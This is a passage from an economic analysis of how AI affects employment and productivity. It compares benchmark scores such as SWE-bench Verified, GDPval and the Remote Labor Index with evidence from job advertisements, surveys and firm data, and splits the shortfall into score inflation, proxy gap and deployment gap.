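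Since November 2022, employment of this age group had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others. The 19% is the relative gap between the two (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), not the share of these jobs that AI eliminated, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that the gap shrinks after they adjust for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that national surveys show smaller gaps.

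Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but did not meet the usual definition of unemployed. Employers in exposed occupations could still have hired fewer young people, if many of those they didn't hire found other work.

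Job advertisements can reveal a change in hiring before it has much effect on total employment. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, studied 34.8 million US advertisements from 1,784 listed companies. They first measured how much AI agents were being used, with data from OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to hundreds of models. They then estimated each company's exposure from its share price:

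r = α + βF + γm + ε

Here r is the company's weekly stock return, F is that week's growth in agent use, m is the market's return, and ε is the remaining variation. A high β means the company's shares tend to rise relative to the market when agent use grows quickly.

Companies whose β was one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months. The difference was 4.73% after September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, an improved programming agent. The difference was mainly in non-senior jobs. In the months before the release, β had no significant relation to hiring.

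A company that would otherwise have placed 1,000 job advertisements would have placed roughly 950 to 980. This estimate compares companies, so it does not show how many jobs the economy lost. β is also an indirect measure of exposure. Companies with a high β were somewhat more likely to mention AI agents in later financial reports, but investors may have bought their shares for reasons that also affected hiring.

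### Where automation was already substantial

Programming accounts for much of AI use. Borri and colleagues report that coding made up 33.2% of a sample of OpenRouter's tokens between June and October 2026. A coding request uses about six times as many tokens as one outside coding and agent work, so coding's share of requests was only about 11%. Developers probably also make up a larger share of OpenRouter's customers than of the workforce.

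Other evidence supports this conclusion. According to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, young workers lost ground particularly in software development and customer service. Many developers in METR's second experiment withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI, which suggests that they found the tools useful.

Demand for some freelance writing had changed even earlier. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study by Teutloff and others that found ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20–50%, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

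### The sum for coding

The split from section 1, S − R = (S − V) + (V − A) + (A − R), is easiest to apply to coding, because METR's study of maintainers provides S and A for the same models and tasks. The five models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks (S), and maintainers would have accepted about 33% (A) after METR's adjustment for the human baseline. The gap is 24 points when calculated from the unrounded percentages.

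R has to be an assumption, because the surveys count firms and workers rather than finished tasks. If R was 5%, models mostly assisted programmers in late 2025. If it was 25%, they did a quarter of such repairs themselves, with a person only reviewing the result. The total gap between S and R is 53 points in the first case and 33 in the second.

The remaining choice is how to classify the 24 points. As in section 6, broken patches count as inflation, and working patches rejected for their style count towards the proxy gap. METR did not report how the adjusted gap divides between the two, so the table shows results for several possible splits.

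| Share of the 24 points due to broken code | Inflation, S − V (points) | Proxy gap, V − A (points) | Deployment gap, A − R (points) | Inflation as a share of S − R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 8 to 28 | 0 |
| One-third | 8 | 16 | 8 to 28 | 15 to 25 |
| Two-thirds | 16 | 8 | 8 to 28 | 31 to 49 |
| All | 24 | 0 | 8 to 28 | 46 to 74 |

Benchmark inflation could therefore account for anywhere from none of the shortfall, if the tests measured exactly what they were meant to measure, to up to three-quarters of it, if every refused patch was a grading error. The middle rows, where inflation accounts for between 15% and 49% of the shortfall, are the most plausible because some refusals reflected grading errors and others did not.

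These shares do not depend on A, which cancels out of S − R. A is probably too high for programming in general, because most of METR's tasks were short repairs and models did worse on longer work. A lower A would widen the proxy gap and narrow the deployment gap by the same amount, but would not change inflation.

Errors in V matter more. OpenAI's audit implied that 16.4% of Verified's tasks were faulty. If the five models failed all of those, they solved about 69% of the sound tasks (0.58/0.836). Strict tests would then have lowered their score by 11 points, enough to cancel most or all of the inflation in the middle rows. METR's own check suggests a much smaller correction, because the tests had wrongly rejected a patch on only one of 27 tasks. Memorised fixes would make the inflation larger.

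The inputs for late 2026 come from different models and tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 96% on Verified and 69% on DeepSWE, whose tasks are new. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49% on FrontierCode 2.0, which uses maintainers' standards. If R had risen to 30%, simply subtracting each figure from the one before it would give 27 points of inflation, a proxy gap of 20 points and a deployment gap of 19 points, so inflation would be 41% of the total.

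That overstates inflation, because DeepSWE's tasks are also much longer than Verified's. If Opus 5 would solve 90% of new repairs as short as Verified's, inflation would fall from 27 points to 6, or 9% of the total, and the other 21 points would move to the proxy gap. The 49% also underestimates A for ordinary work, because Cognition chose hard tasks and strict criteria.

For coding, score inflation probably accounted for between a tenth and a half of the gap between benchmark scores and automation. The upper end holds only if a large share of the code was broken and R was high.

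### The sum for freelance projects

In autumn 2025, GPT-5 scored 39.0% on GDPval and passed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If someone had used the GDPval score to predict how much freelance work GPT-5 could do, nearly all of the 37-point difference would have been a proxy gap. GDPval used newly written tasks and human expert judges, so there is little reason to think that V was far below 39%. The deployment gap could hardly have exceeded two points, because GPT-5 did acceptable work on so few projects.

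By November 2026, Fable 5.2 had passed 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index projects. This score measures whether a client would accept the work, so S and A differ only by the judges' errors. If the judges wrongly passed 5% of the bad projects, the true rate would be (0.413 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 38%. If models did 5% of such projects in practice, the score would exceed that share by 36 points, with 3 points due to inflation and 33 to the deployment gap.

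The shortfall went from almost all proxy gap to almost all deployment gap, partly because S is now a better test. The size of the new deployment gap is weak evidence about resistance to AI, because the model had only just been released.

### If the scores had been an illusion

People who think the scores were largely an illusion can cite company accounts, where the savings should appear if AI could do the same work at a much lower cost. Orrell reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, found that revenue per worker and profit margins had risen at the seven largest technology companies but not at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Together with the leaked solutions and faulty tests described in earlier sections, this makes it reasonable to doubt that the models ever had the abilities their scores implied.

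Models improved steeply on the Remote Labor Index, which uses private tasks that people judge by hand. If the doubters were right, models should not have improved on such tasks, and customers should have lost interest as they discovered how little the models could do. Borri and colleagues report that monthly use on OpenRouter instead grew from 21 trillion tokens in September 2025 to 483 trillion a year later.

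Growth in token use is an imperfect measure of growth in useful work, because agents use many tokens per task and some of the growth may reflect customers moving to OpenRouter from elsewhere. But customers paid for these tokens, and they are unlikely to have bought 23 times as many if they kept getting worthless results. Slok's comparison is better evidence that few companies had turned AI into profit than that the models lacked ability. Competition can also lead companies to pass savings on to customers before the savings show up in margins.

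### Sound scores on the wrong tasks

Another explanation is that models did become very good at the tasks in benchmarks, but most jobs consist of other tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. A program can check whether code passes a test or an answer is correct, but not whether a research project asked a good question.

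In the trial cited as support, AI agents carried out open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence that a gap exists, but it cannot show that the gap is growing, because that would require comparing at least two generations of models.

On this view, automation should begin where results are easy to check and where the necessary knowledge is written down. The employment data fit both predictions fairly well. Coding was among the first kinds of work to change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend on formal, documented knowledge, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a decline in routine clerical jobs and more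 demand for skilled technical ones.

The Remote Labor Index fits this explanation less well. No program can verify an animated advertisement or a floor plan, but models improved quickly on such projects too. The projects have precise, complete briefs, so the work may be harder to check than code without being fully open-ended. Epoch's experiment with its own office work is closer to what Kapoor and colleagues mean, and the newest models it tested still produced nothing that met the standard for an employee.

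### Real ability, slow adoption

A model may also be able to do work that it is not yet used for. Kapoor and colleagues agree, and expect the pace of adoption to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that even a transformative technology can be "normal", as electricity was.

The best evidence for slow adoption is that people who do similar work differ in whether they use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that workers used generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but that fewer than half did so in most of them. Anyone can buy access to the leading models, so a lack of model ability cannot easily explain why one accountant uses them and another does not. Some of the difference may still be sensible if the second accountant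 has clients or records that the models handle badly.

Low use limits the economic effect. In a US survey by Yotzov and colleagues, employees used AI for about 1.8 hours a week on average. If it doubled their speed during those hours, a 40-hour week would produce 41.8 hours' worth of work, a gain of 4.5%. The revised estimate is only 0.6%, or about a quarter of an hour a week, which means that AI made those 1.8 hours about 13% more productive. Slow adoption therefore explains part of the small productivity effect, and modest gains during use explain the rest. The 13% is rough, because executives may not notice small savings and employees may spend the saved time on something else.

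If slow adoption were the only obstacle, old models should gain users without improving. OpenRouter's data partly support this. Monthly use of agents rose from 0.82 trillion tokens in June 2025 to 1.82 trillion in September, although agents' share of all use stayed between 8.2% and 8.7%. At that pace, their use would have grown about 24-fold over the following year, but it grew about 200-fold, and their share reached 76.8%. The acceleration followed the release of Claude Code 2.0 and a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so better products mattered as well as the gradual spread of existing ones.

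This is a weak test because three months is a short baseline and other models came out during it. The monthly totals also don't separate old models from new ones. A better test would track how many customers use a single unchanged model for tasks it could already do, in companies that had not tried it before.

Danish data provide evidence of another delay, between adopting AI and changing the workforce. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each with its own earlier employment trend. Relative to firms that had not adopted AI, their employment was 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. All of the gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. The effect was too small to show in national employment.

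A slow reorganisation would make the gap grow, but so would switching to better models, which these firms could also do in the meantime. The firms also chose to adopt AI, and some may have done so because they already expected to hire less.

Several obstacles can keep a company from using a model for work that the model could do acceptably. If the model is unreliable, someone has to check every result, because the company can't tell in advance which ones will be good. Running the model and checking its work can cost more than having a person do the task. Reorganising also takes time, because the company has to decide who answers for the model's mistakes and change jobs that combine tasks the model can do with tasks it can't.

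### Forecasts of a delayed effect

Executives expect larger effects soon. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment at their firms by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs in the four countries. British executives who expected cuts thought about two-thirds would come from hiring fewer people, which is also how the gap for young workers arose. But US employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

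The same executives have been good at forecasting their firms' sales and employment a year ahead, which is some reason to trust them. But that record comes mostly from ordinary business conditions, and nobody has a record of forecasting the effects of AI over three years. Their forecasts have also become more pessimistic. In early 2025, British executives expected a 0.8% cut in employment, and by the following winter they expected 1.4%.

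In *Import AI 464*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects much faster change. He cites the Remote Labor Index and bets that AI will gain economically useful abilities faster than people can find new work in which they have an advantage. Companies with few or no employees would then take over parts of the economy. These new companies would avoid the slow reorganisation that existing firms face, because they would have no existing jobs to rearrange.

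According to Orrell's summary, the revised executive survey forecasts that AI's contribution to annual productivity growth will rise from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points over the next few years. If Clark is right, that forecast is far too low, and surveys of existing firms may miss much of the change because it would happen in companies that do not yet exist.
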